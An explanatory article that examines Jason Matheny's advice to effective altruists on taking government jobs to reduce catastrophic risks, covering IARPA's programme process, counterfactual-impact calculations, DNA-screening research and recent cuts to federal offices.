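# Jason Matheny's advice on government careers for reducing global catastrophic risks

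## How Matheny came to work in government

Jason Matheny is an American economist who directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) from 2015 to 2018 and now heads RAND, a US nonprofit policy research organisation. IARPA funds outside researchers to work on hard problems for US intelligence agencies. While he ran it, Matheny urged people worried about global catastrophic risks to take government jobs, even if only for two years. Global catastrophic risks are threats of worldwide harm, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Some are also existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

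Matheny's best-known advice went to effective altruists, who use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good with money and careers. Their movement was first known for cheap ways to prevent disease in poor countries. Its members came to worry about bioweapons and asteroids because they compare whole causes as well as the charities within a cause. Matheny had made much the same shift some years earlier.

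### From malaria to engineered viruses

Matheny (2017) told an audience of effective altruists at Harvard that he started college planning to become an architect. Shortly after graduating, he came across a stray copy of the World Bank's 1993 *World Development Report*, which compared health programmes by their cost per disability-adjusted life year averted. (The unit adds together years lost to early death and years lived in poor health.) He learned from it that health programmes could save millions of lives for less than about $1,000 per life, and that the best programmes did so much more per dollar than the worst that the choice of what to fund had a huge effect.

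RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), a profile from Matheny's first summer there, says he found the report in the library while still at college. In that version, he was struck by the number of people who died each year of vaccine-preventable diseases, about 2.5 million, most of them children. The difference is small, but both versions are recollections from twenty or more years later, and he told the first to people he was trying to recruit.

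Matheny left architecture for public health and spent several years working on malaria, tuberculosis and HIV, mostly in South Asia. In 2002, scientists announced that they had built a poliovirus from scratch, assembling its genome from chemical components with no natural virus to copy from. The method alarmed Matheny and his colleagues, some of whom had spent decades eradicating smallpox. Polio itself did not alarm him much, since vaccines against it already existed, but somebody might use the method to recreate smallpox or the 1918 influenza, which by his figure killed over 50 million people in a year, or to make something worse than anything in nature.

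Matheny told RAND in 2022 that building a new virus cost about $100,000, while developing a vaccine cost more than $1 billion, a ratio of 10,000 to 1 in favour of the attacker.

So he moved from natural diseases to engineered ones. While reading about biotechnology and risk, he kept seeing the name of Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, a small unit that studies long-range threats. Matheny emailed him at an address he was not sure was right. Marshall replied and invited him to visit, and that was Matheny's introduction to national security. Lifeboat Foundation's *Jason G. Matheny, MBA, MPH*, a biography from before his government career, describes him as a health economist at the Center for Biosecurity who assessed the risks of biological weapons and pandemics. He also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a now-closed Oxford research centre that studied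 threats to humanity's survival, and co-founded New Harvest, a nonprofit that supports new agricultural biotechnologies. By 2017 he therefore had some experience with global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks, the three causes he discussed in the Harvard talk.

### The 2007 paper on extinction

In 2007 Matheny published "Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction" in the journal *Risk Analysis*. The paper applied the World Bank report's approach, measuring cost per unit of good done, to human extinction. As an example, it estimated the cost-effectiveness of a plan to detect all near-Earth asteroids over a century and deflect any on course to hit Earth. Asteroids suit this kind of estimate because their probability of impact can be estimated from the record of past impacts, while there is no such record for engineered viruses.

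The calculation is one of expected value: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects*, updated Matheny's estimate and applied it to the surveys that astronomers have actually carried out since the 1990s. The formula is short:

cost per life saved = C ÷ (P × D × A)

C is the cost of the surveys, about $600 million. P is the probability of an impact in the next century, leaving aside what the surveys found. D is the expected number of deaths from an impact. A is the chance that early warning averts those deaths, and Newberry uses 1 in 20 as a placeholder for it.

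An asteroid between one and ten kilometres across would kill perhaps a quarter of humanity but not cause extinction. For asteroids of this size, P is 1 in 5,000 and D is 1.9 billion, so the surveys save 19,000 lives in expectation, at about $31,600 each. For asteroids of ten kilometres or more, P falls to 1 in 1.5 million, but Newberry assumes a 1% chance that such an impact causes extinction, which would also prevent all future human lives. If humanity stays on Earth and has 10<sup>14</sup> lives ahead of it, D is 10<sup>12</sup> and the surveys cost about $18,000 per life saved. If humanity instead spreads through the Solar System, the same surveys save some 500 million lives per dollar.

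Those last two figures differ only in the assumed size of the future. Newberry estimates that the most effective traditional charities save a life for about $3,500, so on the two more modest calculations a donor would do better to buy bed nets than to fund asteroid detection. The case for putting extinction first depends on the future being very long or very populous, and on future people counting as much as present ones.

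The philosopher Derek Parfit had supplied the moral half of this. He argued that if all generations count equally, the gap between a catastrophe that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is far larger than the gap between no catastrophe and the 99% one. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective* traces the published estimates that rest on this reasoning, beginning with Matheny's on asteroids and followed by others on climate change and pandemics. It also reports Alexandrie and Eden's objection that the reasoning doesn't single out extinction, since bed nets also do good mainly by changing how many people live.

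Matheny still thinks much as he did in 2007. Asked in 2022 how he hoped history would remember him, he told RAND that he would like to have reduced the risk of extinction by 0.00000001 percent or more. He was partly joking, but with 10<sup>14</sup> future lives at stake, a reduction of that size would save 10,000 lives in expectation.

### How IARPA funds research

By then Matheny knew what he wanted studied, but he still had to decide what to do about it himself. He thought that others, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute, were better at research than he was. As he recalled in 2017, he asked himself "how could I deliver more funding to people who were smarter than me?" He may have been too modest, since others were still updating his paper fourteen years later. But his reasoning holds even if he was a good researcher, because a person with a research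 budget can pay for far more work than one researcher can do.

Matheny joined IARPA in 2009, according to a 2015 interview in IEEE Spectrum, *IARPA's New Director Wants You to Surprise Him*. He began as a program manager, a technical expert who joins a research agency for a limited term, designs a research programme and decides whom to fund. He later led IARPA's Office for Anticipating Surprise, and he became the agency's director in August 2015.

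IARPA dates from 2006 and is modeled on the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder. IARPA sets specific problems and recruits university laboratories, companies and other institutions to solve them, as Eaves (2017) explained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Matheny described the process in detail in a 2023 Statecraft interview, *How to Predict the Future*.

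It starts with a person and an idea. Office directors recruit program managers for technical knowledge, creativity, tolerance of risk and their likely success at selling a programme. The candidate then pitches one, and the pitch has to answer a standard set of questions named after George Heilmeier, a former head of DARPA:

- What is the programme trying to do?
- How do people do this today, and where does current practice fall short?
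- What is new in the approach, and why should it succeed?
- Who cares, and what would success change?
- What risks does it carry?
- What will it cost?
- How long will it take, and which midterm and final tests will show whether it is working?

The pitch goes through several rounds of review, starting with the office director. Matheny compared the process to a cross between a dissertation defence and a pitch to a venture capitalist. Reviewers want a problem that is hard but possible, with a chance of success somewhere between 5% and 50%. They reject ideas that break the laws of physics, and they tend to reject easy ideas too, even valuable ones that everybody else has neglected. Matheny thought that rejecting those easy but valuable ideas was a mistake on policy grounds. Before a programme starts, the agency considers whether to keep it secret. It usually doesn't, partly because the academics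 it needs seldom have security clearances.

Once the programme is approved, the manager picks several research teams, alone or with a small panel. The teams work in parallel on the same problem, and all are scored on the same measures. Outside bodies usually do the scoring. These are often federally funded research centres, whose income is steady enough that they can deliver bad news. Matheny said that a quarter of a programme's budget goes on testing and evaluation. Each year, teams that are falling behind lose their funding. Managers usually leave within five years.

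Matheny himself pointed out that the Heilmeier list has no question about whether somebody else would do the work anyway. As director, he did add questions about theft and misuse of the technology. In 2015 he told IEEE Spectrum that IARPA looked for problems that industry and academia would not solve without its money, but in 2023 he told Statecraft that agencies of this type tend not to check rigorously who else is funding a problem. Career advice can leave out the same question. In that context, counterfactual impact means the difference between what happens because someone takes a job and what would have happened if someone else had taken it.

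Matheny's own largest programme, Aggregative Contingent Estimation, shows both what a manager can do and the limits of the job's power. It was a forecasting tournament that ran from 2010 to 2015. More than 20,000 people made over 2 million judgments on hundreds of questions about world events, such as who would win an election or which countries would go to war, and IARPA scored their forecasts. The main finding was that averaged forecasts were more accurate than individual ones. Matheny explains this by treating each forecast as the truth plus random error plus systematic bias. Averaging many forecasts cancels much of the random error, and it also cancels some of the bias if the forecasters draw on different information and ways of thinking. Averaging only the forecasts of people with consistently good records, whom the researchers called superforecasters, worked better than averaging everyone's,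 but picking out the single best forecaster did not.

The research succeeded, and thousands of intelligence analysts went on to use crowd forecasting tools that grew out of IARPA's work. But the effort ran only until about 2019, and by 2023 Matheny knew of nothing like it still running in the US agencies, although British intelligence had set up its own version. The analysts had liked it, he told Statecraft, but their managers had little reason to keep it going, and it faded without protection from senior leaders and its own budget. Program managers choose what gets researched but don't control whether anyone uses the results.

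### Later posts

After IARPA, Matheny became founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET now lists him among its alumni (*Jason Matheny*). In 2021 he joined the Biden White House, where he led policy on technology and national security (*Jason Matheny Biography*, 2023, a congressional hearing document). He became president and chief executive of RAND in July 2022. RAND's *Leadership* page still listed him in that role in July 2026.

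### Talks and interviews

Matheny never wrote his advice up as a guide. It comes from talks and interviews, and several of those are mainly about something else.

- 2015: the IEEE Spectrum interview is mostly about IARPA's research, but it ends with a direct invitation to scientists and engineers to pitch a programme and spend a few years in government.
- 7 August 2016: EA Global's *Government Driven Science & Technology* (2016) was a 20-minute slot at the effective altruism movement's main conference, in Berkeley. Its title points to research policy more than careers. The Effective Altruism Forum's page for Matheny's talk has no transcript.
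- 13 January 2017: CFR's *Superforecasters, Software, and Spies* (2017), a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, covers how IARPA selects projects. It also has direct advice, for young scientists at the start of their careers.
- 3 June 2017: the Harvard talk, also for EA Global, is direct career advice almost throughout and by some way the fullest statement of it.
- 2017: the Belfer Center's *The Public Policy Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* is a public conversation at Harvard with Eric Rosenbach, a former Pentagon chief of staff. Its subject is AI policy, so it bears on the advice only as background.
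- 2018: IARPA's *Disbelief to Doubt*, the agency's podcast, recorded a two-part interview that it released only in November 2024. Matheny talks there about his early career and about the "force multiplier" idea that drew him to the agency. That is the reasoning behind the advice more than the advice itself.
- 2023: the Statecraft interview is about how IARPA works. Near the end Matheny remarks that people underestimate what they could contribute to the most important problems, which comes close to career advice.
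- 2023: ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter on China and technology, interviewed Matheny as head of RAND. This too is a policy interview, useful mainly as background.

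## Why he thinks government jobs have unusual leverage

In the Harvard talk, Matheny argued that someone in the right government job can do an enormous amount of good in two to five years. His argument was partly about money, and partly about the powers that only governments have and how few people worried about catastrophic risks apply for jobs where they could use those powers.

### The argument

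Matheny said he joined IARPA to multiply the work of researchers better than himself. Program managers there are typically in their thirties and have a few years of laboratory experience. The agency gives each of them several tens of millions of dollars and wide freedom to spend it. In 2017 he told an audience that as a manager he had been trying to "fund the 100 or so best scientists", according to Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review*. Agency directors can steer hundreds of millions of dollars, and sometimes billions.

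This only works if the manager picks better projects than the next person would, since IARPA would presumably have spent the money either way. Matheny thought there was room to do better. Funders often have a panel of experts discuss proposals, and he told the same audience that this works badly because the loudest or most senior person often gets their way. He thought anonymous judging and simple averages work better.

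The people who write the federal budget handle larger sums. Matheny said that even fairly junior staff at the White House Office of Management and Budget, which helps set the president's budget request, influence multi-billion-dollar decisions. He said much the same of staff on the congressional appropriations committees. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit rooted in effective altruism that gives advice on careers with high social impact, offers one reason to believe him in its guide *Working in US AI policy* (2019). Elected officials have to be generalists, so they rely on specialists to set priorities as well as to carry them out.

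Only governments decide whether to go to war, which weapons to field, and how to build new technologies into larger critical systems. Matheny later told Statecraft that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were multi-trillion-dollar decisions, so making forecasts more accurate by just one percentage point would be worth tens of billions of dollars. That is roughly 1% of the cost of the wars. The estimate rests on the large assumption that the people deciding on war would have acted on the better forecast.

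When Matheny worked at the White House, he found that urgent work crowded out important work. If the president was meeting an ambassador, staff had to prepare for it, however little that country mattered to the next fifty years. He told ChinaTalk's Schneider this in 2023, in *RAND's Matheny on the Science & Art of Public Policy*, where he also discussed the October 2022 controls on exporting advanced chips to China. A policy that large needed agreement from a significant number of departments. The White House team also drew on analysis that CSET and other think tanks had already done, because staff had so little time to think. By the time the government announced the controls, Matheny had been at RAND for three months. Only the government could have made this decision, but it needed the work of a great many people inside and outside government.

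His remaining reason was the shortage of applicants. In 2017 he said that government was nowhere near saturated with effective altruists, and that agencies had trouble filling some fairly junior posts that could have a high impact. People who understood both a technology and the policy around it were especially hard to find.

In 2023 he made a more general claim, telling Statecraft that when few people work on a problem, their absence is "Bayesian evidence" that it will be easier to solve than a popular one. Many people have already tried the popular problem and failed, so it is probably hard. Suppose half of all problems are easy, and a serious attempt solves an easy problem 50% of the time and a hard one 5% of the time. A problem nobody has tried has a 50% chance of being easy, but after five failed attempts that chance falls to about 4%.

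The inference is weaker when people have stayed away for a good reason. Experts may have looked at the problem and judged it hopeless without saying so, or somebody may be working on it in secret, which is fairly common in intelligence. Matheny's test for neglect was to spend a few days finding out who is working on the problem, and that could miss both. Similarly, a job that nobody wants may carry less influence than it seems to.

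### What the $10 billion example leaves out

Matheny put numbers on the case of the junior budget official. Even a 10% chance of affecting a $10 billion decision, he said, means a billion dollars in expectation. The multiplication is right, but the billion is the amount of money the official can expect to influence. The good that the official does is a different quantity, and it needs two more numbers:

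value added = P × B × (G − R)

P is the chance of affecting the decision, and B is the amount of money at stake. G is how much the official improves the spending, as a fraction of B. R is how much a replacement with the same chance of affecting the decision would have improved it.

Matheny's example stops at P × B. If the official improves the spending by 1% and a replacement would have improved nothing, the value added is $10 million, a hundredth of the headline figure. It falls to $5 million if the replacement would have made half that improvement, and to zero if the replacement would have done just as well, however large the budget. The 1% is an illustration, and the value added is proportional to it.

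Matheny himself supposed that the money agency directors control might be only 10% as effective as funding given outside a bureaucracy, and he still thought the expected value was large. The same discount reduces the junior official's $10 million to $1 million, or to $500,000 if the replacement is half as good, which is still impressive for one decision by one junior employee.

The 10% chance deserves as much suspicion as the 1% improvement, because many people weigh in on a $10 billion decision. If fifty of them each claimed a billion dollars in expectation, their claims would total $50 billion.

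The shortage of applicants matters because if the alternative is a vacancy or a poor hire, R is low and taking the job does more good. But agencies do fill most hard-to-fill posts eventually, and an official who has never thought about human extinction may still be very good at spotting a badly designed nuclear safety programme. On AI policy, 80,000 Hours admits that it doesn't know how much concern about long-term outcomes improves people's decisions compared with those of a typical talented official, which is close to admitting that it doesn't know G − R.

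Matheny's $10 billion example therefore has the same gap that he found in the Heilmeier questions: it leaves out counterfactual impact.

### Testing the claim on his own record

In the talk, Matheny gave Fun GCAT (Functional Genomic and Computational Assessment of Threats) as his example of what a program manager can do. John Julias, a biologist, ran the program with a budget of more than $50 million. The aim was to improve the screening of DNA orders, so that a company would notice if it was asked to make a piece of a dangerous virus. This danger first brought Matheny into national security.

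Older screening software compared each DNA order with a list of known dangerous sequences. It ignored what a sequence does and could not handle very short or heavily engineered ones. According to IARPA's *Fun GCAT* page, researchers built software to identify which organism each sequence comes from, what it does, and how dangerous it is. The programme ran from June 2017 to September 2022. IARPA reports a 500-fold gain in computational efficiency over the state of the art and stable performance on sequences shorter than 50 base pairs, the "letters" of DNA.

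Some of the organisations IARPA paid now supply working screening tools. In *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025) tested six tools for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. They used 999 DNA fragments, about half of them dangerous, with the labels hidden. Every tool caught at least 95% of the dangerous fragments and classified at least 97% of all fragments correctly.

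Three of the six have a link to IARPA:

- UltraSEQ comes from Battelle, a research organisation that won a Fun GCAT contract for threat assessment software, as reported in Intelligence Community News' *Battelle tapped for IARPA Fun GCAT program*.
- SeqScreen comes from Rice University and Signature Science, another Fun GCAT contractor.
- FAST-NA comes from the defence contractor Raytheon BBN, which adapted it from software for detecting malware. IARPA sponsored that early work, described by Beal, Wyschogrod and colleagues (2019), in *Applicability of FAST-NA to Nucleic Acid Screening*, though their report doesn't label it as part of Fun GCAT.

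It is less clear whether Fun GCAT paid for UltraSEQ and SeqScreen themselves. The other three tools, from different organisations, also passed, so DNA companies would probably have had decent baseline screening without IARPA's contractors. Some companies were already screening orders in the early 2000s (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). But NIST deliberately chose clear-cut fragments of about 200 base pairs, while Fun GCAT targeted shorter and stranger sequences. The test provides little evidence about those sequences, where Fun GCAT's contribution may well have been larger.

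Screening software helps only if DNA suppliers use it, and a research agency can't require them to. Epstein and colleagues at RAND describe how unsteady US policy has been. Government guidance was voluntary from 2010. A 2024 framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. An executive order rescinded it in May 2025, and the replacement missed its August deadline.

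The new policy came out on 5 November 2026. Federally funded buyers will have to use suppliers whose screening software NIST has verified, and the rules take full effect in October 2027. The policy does not cover privately funded buyers, and a future administration can revise it, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. If the research behind Fun GCAT proves useful through this policy, that will have taken a decade from the programme's start and the work of many people who were never at IARPA.

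Matheny's added questions for new programmes cost far less than $50 million and applied to more than one field of research. They asked, among other things:

- How long would a major rival state need to turn the technology into a weapon after learning of it? How long would a terrorist group with the resources Al Qaeda had in the 2000s need?
- If somebody leaked, stole or copied it, would the United States regret having developed it?
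- How might foreign intelligence services misread the programme?
- Can defences come before the offensive capability, or alongside it?
- Can the design make the technology harder to steal, copy or mass-produce?

Matheny thought it prudent to assume at least a 10% chance that a rival would steal a classified technology. These questions show how one director can change what every program manager has to think about, an influence that budget figures don't capture. But in the Statecraft interview he didn't name any program that the questions had stopped or reshaped, so their effect is hard to judge.

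His part in the White House strategy for AI research and development is even harder to assess, because many people contribute to a strategy like this. He said at Harvard that IARPA "co-led" the strategy and also led White House groups on the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology. He later said that it can take years to learn whether a policy worked, and that one person's effect on a group effort is hard to isolate. He gave this as a reason why policy careers depend so heavily on personal trust. It is also a reason to be careful with anyone's account of their own influence, including Matheny's.

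The crowd forecasting effort gives the clearest evidence on how long an insider's gains last. It faded in about 2019, only about a year after Matheny left IARPA, and he knew of no US successor. This happened despite strong early support. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, and two senior colleagues protected the research although they weren't sure it would work. Analysts liked the tools because they could see, for example, whether colleagues thought conflict in Kashmir was becoming more likely, and then look at the reasons.

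He was unsure why institutions drop methods that work. He mentioned the economist Robin Hanson's cynical explanation, that leaders care more about protecting their status than about accuracy, and that crowd forecasts threaten their status. He told Schneider that Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who study human judgment, had given him a milder explanation: managers often want decisions that look safe to whoever sets their pay, and a betting market is hard to defend to a board of directors.

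When Matheny worked at the White House, officials there made some of the country's most consequential decisions while short of sleep and with no time to read. He had already spent years funding research on predicting the consequences of actions, and he told Statecraft that he would have loved a tool for putting such questions to analysts.

In a 2017 talk quoted in Government Executive, he said that agencies took up the results of 70% of IARPA's projects. He thought 50% would be healthier, since a higher rate meant the problems were too easy. Crowd forecasting presumably counted as a success, but the rate only measures whether agencies take up a tool, and even a popular one may be gone a few years later. Crowd forecasting survived mostly outside the US agencies, in the published findings and a British version called Cosmic Bazaar. The DNA tools UltraSEQ and SeqScreen also don't depend on a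 sympathetic manager in the intelligence agencies, because Battelle sells UltraSEQ and SeqScreen is open source.

### Budget per official

Matheny is only one official, and an unusually successful one. To look across the whole government, 80,000 Hours divided the discretionary federal budget, which Congress sets each year, by the number of officials at different levels. The text introducing its table gives that budget as $1.2 trillion, but the results match the 2022 figure of $1.7 trillion in a footnote. The last column below shows the results using $1.2 trillion.

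| Group | People | Budget per person, $1.7 trillion | Budget per person, $1.2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All federal staff except postal workers | 2.3 million | $700,000 | $520,000 |
| Federal staff in Washington, DC | 370,000 | $4.6 million | $3.2 million |
| Senior executives and political appointees | 12,000 | $142 million | $100 million |
| Political appointees | 4,000 | $425 million | $300 million |

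80,000 Hours warns that the table counts the same money several times. An appointee, a senior executive and a junior employee can't each control the whole budget they share. 80,000 Hours guesses that the method greatly overstates the influence of junior people and understates that of senior ones. This weakens Matheny's claim about junior staff but doesn't refute it, because he had particular offices in mind. A few budget staff who review a whole agency's spending may matter far more than the average employee. An average doesn't show whether they do, because it measures money per person, not how much freedom anyone has to redirect it.

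80,000 Hours also interviewed officials, and most of the mid-level and senior ones could describe a large positive impact they had made, such as starting programmes worth tens of millions of dollars, saving hundreds of millions, or moving billions to a better use. 80,000 Hours could not vet these stories, and concluded only that such officials feel they can sometimes have a large influence. People asked about their achievements are also unlikely to volunteer their mistakes.

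The officials said they had stopped unintentionally harmful policies more often than they had brought about remarkably good ones. That is encouraging, because spotting a bad idea is usually easier than getting a good one through. It also makes the claims harder to check, since someone else might have stopped the same policy soon afterwards.

80,000 Hours thinks that the median person who goes into AI policy will have little social impact, because a large effect requires being in the right office at the right time, with the right expertise and the foresight to use it. It still recommends the path because the few who do meet those conditions could have an enormous effect, so the high expected value comes mainly from a small number of careers. Its rough model of promotion suggests that an average federal employee in Washington spends 6% of a career, or about two years out of 35, in the senior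 executive ranks, though most never reach them.

### Compared with earning to give

Effective altruists have often considered earning to give instead, which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the income. Matheny compared the two in passing when he said that Julias's $50 million was more than he himself could have expected to earn in a lifetime.

One reason to expect such a gap, according to 80,000 Hours, is that people compete hard for well-paid jobs because everybody wants more money, but far fewer have a personal reason to want influence over a government budget. The same effort should therefore give someone influence over more money in government. 80,000 Hours accepts that government money is less flexible than a donor's but thinks the advantage remains. The argument is most convincing for obscure, modestly paid posts. It is weaker for senior political posts, because 80,000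 Hours describes the shortcut to them, through universities and think tanks, as extremely competitive.

But nearly all of a donation is new money for the cause, because the donor would otherwise have spent most of it privately, whereas the program manager's $50 million was going to research anyway. If the manager spends it 1% better than a replacement would have, the gain is $500,000, or $100,000 a year over a five-year term. A well-paid professional could donate that much. If the manager spends it 10% better, the gain is $1 million a year, which very few donors could match. Both figures would be lower because government money is less flexible. A typical program manager's advantage over earning to give therefore depends much less on the size of the budget than on being clearly better than the next candidate.

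## Which jobs he recommended and how to get them

At Harvard in 2017, Matheny named about two dozen government bodies where he thought effective altruists could do a lot of good, sorted by cause. For global health he suggested, among others, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which funds research on vaccines and drugs, and the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran health programmes abroad. For animal welfare he suggested the Department of Agriculture, which sets some of the rules on the treatment of animals, and state legislatures, which can pass laws on slaughter. Most of the list concerned catastrophic risks, the field in which he had spent most of his career.

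### What each office controls

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the congressional appropriations committees shape the federal budget, so staff at either can push for more or less money for nuclear safety, biosecurity or any other federal programme. The junior official in Matheny's $10 billion example worked at OMB. But budget staff deal with whole programmes and don't usually choose which scientists get the money.

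Among research agencies, Matheny named the National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation and four that follow the DARPA model: DARPA itself, IARPA, and their counterparts for homeland security and energy. A program manager at one of those four can get a problem studied even when most experts think it is hopeless. His example, in the Statecraft interview, was stealth aircraft. Engineers had designs that barely showed up on radar but could not work out how to fly them, and DARPA and the Air Force funded the work anyway. A manager can use that freedom to fund work that reduces catastrophic risks, such as DNA screening, or work that does not obviously reduce them, such as stealth aircraft.

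The National Security Council (NSC) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) are White House offices that advise the president. The NSC informs decisions about national security, including whether to go to war, and OSTP studies new technologies and their risks. Someone at either office can change what the president hears before deciding. Matheny saw many opportunities to do this at the NSC. He told Statecraft that others cut intelligence down before it reaches the council, and that a coordinated estimate from all the agencies takes months. The council also had no permanent team to work out how China would respond to a given American action.

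OSTP staff can write plans that outlast the president they work for. When an audience member at the Belfer Center asked whether the Obama administration's plans for AI were dead now that Donald Trump was president, Matheny answered that agencies were still using the Obama AI research strategy to decide what to fund. He co-wrote the strategy and was pleased about it, so he may have overstated its influence.

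His remaining offices deal with weapons and disasters:

- The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment studied questions such as which future weapons might upset nuclear deterrence.
- The Defense Threat Reduction Agency leads the Pentagon's work against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Strategic Command is responsible for US nuclear weapons and their safety.
- The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) develops drugs and vaccines against bioterrorism.
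- The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) plans for worst-case disasters in the United States.
- The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency assess, for example, how far a foreign group has got with biological weapons.

The jobs in this group differ greatly in what a person can change. An official at Strategic Command might make a nuclear accident less likely, and one at BARDA might get a vaccine developed that no company would pay for. An analyst at the Office of Net Assessment could only change what the defence secretary worried about.

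Matheny nevertheless thought that office was one of the most important in government. It had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, according to a commentary from CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. That is about $1.7 million per person, well under the average for federal staff in Washington, whichever of 80,000 Hours' two budget totals is used. CNAS credits the office with foreseeing China's military challenge several decades early. If that is even roughly right, budget per official is a poor way to judge the importance of jobs that mainly produce advice.

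### How to get in

Matheny's practical advice at Harvard was fairly short:

- Treat government as a stint of two to five years if a whole career doesn't appeal.
- Keep moving between government, industry, academia and nonprofits.
- Get to know people in the organisation you want to join.
- Find the biographies of people whose careers you would like to have, and work backwards to the steps that got them there.
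- Learn both a technology and the policy around it.
- Consider working as a contractor or at a think tank.
- Ask 80,000 Hours, which was collecting advice on government jobs.
- Write to Matheny, "mostly because I really need the help."

Moving around keeps people's options open, and he said it also helps agencies, which never learn what works in companies or laboratories if everybody in government arrives straight from university. Short stints also suit the research agencies, where program managers have to leave after about five years.

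Working backwards from official biographies is a sensible way to find out which qualifications are common among senior people, but it reveals little about how often those qualifications lead to a senior post. Others may have taken the same steps and ended up somewhere else, and their biographies are much harder to find.

Many of the people in these jobs are lawyers, but Matheny said just as many are scientists and engineers. He also wanted more philosophers. IARPA's CREATE programme, which he described as applied philosophy, aimed to help intelligence analysts reason and argue better.

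At the Belfer Center event, his main advice to students was to combine technical and policy knowledge. He told them there was "nothing close to the pipeline of expertise" in machine learning and policy that the country would need. He suggested working at OSTP, Congress or OMB, or at companies and think tanks. He made the same point about thesis topics at the effective altruism talk, saying that students could choose the science policy of almost any subject on his list and find that few people had worked on it. That was in 2017, and AI policy in particular has become far more crowded since.

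An undergraduate at the Belfer Center event asked how government could keep such people when companies paid so much more. Matheny admitted it was hard to compete on salary but said the satisfaction of the work made up for the lower pay. Rosenbach, the moderator, told the students they could always work for Facebook later.

Contracting is a bigger part of government than many outsiders realise. Most people working at IARPA were contractors, because the agency needed more kinds of expertise than it could hire directly, especially for short periods. Think tanks offer less direct influence. RAND's government sponsors choose the questions, but Matheny said in ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future* that RAND persuades them to ask a better one perhaps a third of the time. RAND had also just opened a technology and security fellowship that let fellows choose how to spend about 80% of their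 time.

To become a program manager at IARPA, a person needs a top-secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence, whereas DARPA often accepts a lower clearance. IARPA gives new managers little training and judges them mainly on whether they get a program approved. In Matheny's experience, the job attracted academics who were sick of competing for tenure and engineers who wanted to do more than improve online advertising. It put off people who cared a lot about publishing under their own names.

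### Trust and kindness

By 2023 Matheny had worked in the White House and had more advice on how to succeed in government. He told Statecraft that policy careers depend heavily on personal trust, so people who want influence should protect that trust. He also said they should put more weight on being kind than they naturally would under stress, because most of their colleagues could earn much more elsewhere and people prefer to work with someone kind.

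Matheny said the policy world was much more like *The West Wing* than *House of Cards*. He thought companies and universities put up with brilliant jerks more readily than policy offices do because they can measure what the jerks produce. A software company can see when an unpleasant programmer is worth ten pleasant ones. A policy office can't make that calculation, so an unpleasant person there is known only for being unpleasant.

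This is one successful insider's impression, and he didn't discuss the time it takes to earn trust, which makes a two-year stint harder for a newcomer than for someone whose former colleagues already work there. His advice to get to know people before applying helps with this.

He applied the same view to hiring. He told Statecraft that at almost every organisation, 90% of the variation in results depends on whom it hires, keeps and promotes. He gave no source for the figure, which is probably best read as "nearly all". At RAND he looked for people who were kind as well as brilliant and hardworking, because hiring a jerk drives good people off the team. He welcomed eccentricity. Interviewers asked candidates to describe how they had helped a colleague who was struggling with a personal problem.

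For some jobs on long-term issues, RAND's panels also asked about compassion towards future generations. Matheny believed that the two kinds of compassion are highly correlated, but he offered no evidence, and many people are kind to their colleagues without thinking about the distant future. He admitted to ChinaTalk that RAND had no magic way of testing for kindness.

### What has happened to the offices

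The Pentagon closed the Office of Net Assessment, which had introduced Matheny to national security, on 13 March 2025. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered all of its staff reassigned and its contracts cancelled, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). A Pentagon spokesman suggested that the office would reopen with a new focus, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025).

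Hegseth reportedly restored the office that October, with a lower rank and a smaller budget. But an official list of senior posts from the Department of Defense (2026), dated August, still lists it under disestablished positions, with no director after March 2025. Perhaps the office returned without its old director's post, whose holder advised the defence secretary personally. Either way, a job there now differs from the one Matheny recommended.

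The Trump administration cancelled most of USAID's programmes, closed it as an independent agency in July 2025, and moved what was left to the State Department. The White House also made deep cuts to the NSC's staff in May 2025, and President Trump talked that year about phasing out FEMA. IARPA stayed open and got a new director, Russell Miller, in December 2025.

### Federal hiring since January 2025

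The federal workforce as a whole has also shrunk. A government watchdog found that the civilian workforce fell by 11.3% in 2025, with losses at every major agency (Rowland, 2026, *Federal workforce shrank by 256,000 in 2025. Deficit barely moved*). More than 300,000 people left that year (WTOP, 2026, *OPM chief touts hiring push after 300,000 worker departures last year*), so the net fall of 256,000 presumably reflects some new hiring. The total loss since January 2025 was about 340,000 in later jobs data (Just the News, *Federal workforce down 340,000 under Trump, nearing Clinton-era record, jobs data show*).

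People at the start of their careers had a particularly bad year in 2025. In February, Trump limited many departments to one new hire for every four people who left, Government Executive (2025) reported. The same month he cancelled the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which had brought graduate students into government since 1977. The administration also fired thousands of probationary employees, most of them new to their jobs.

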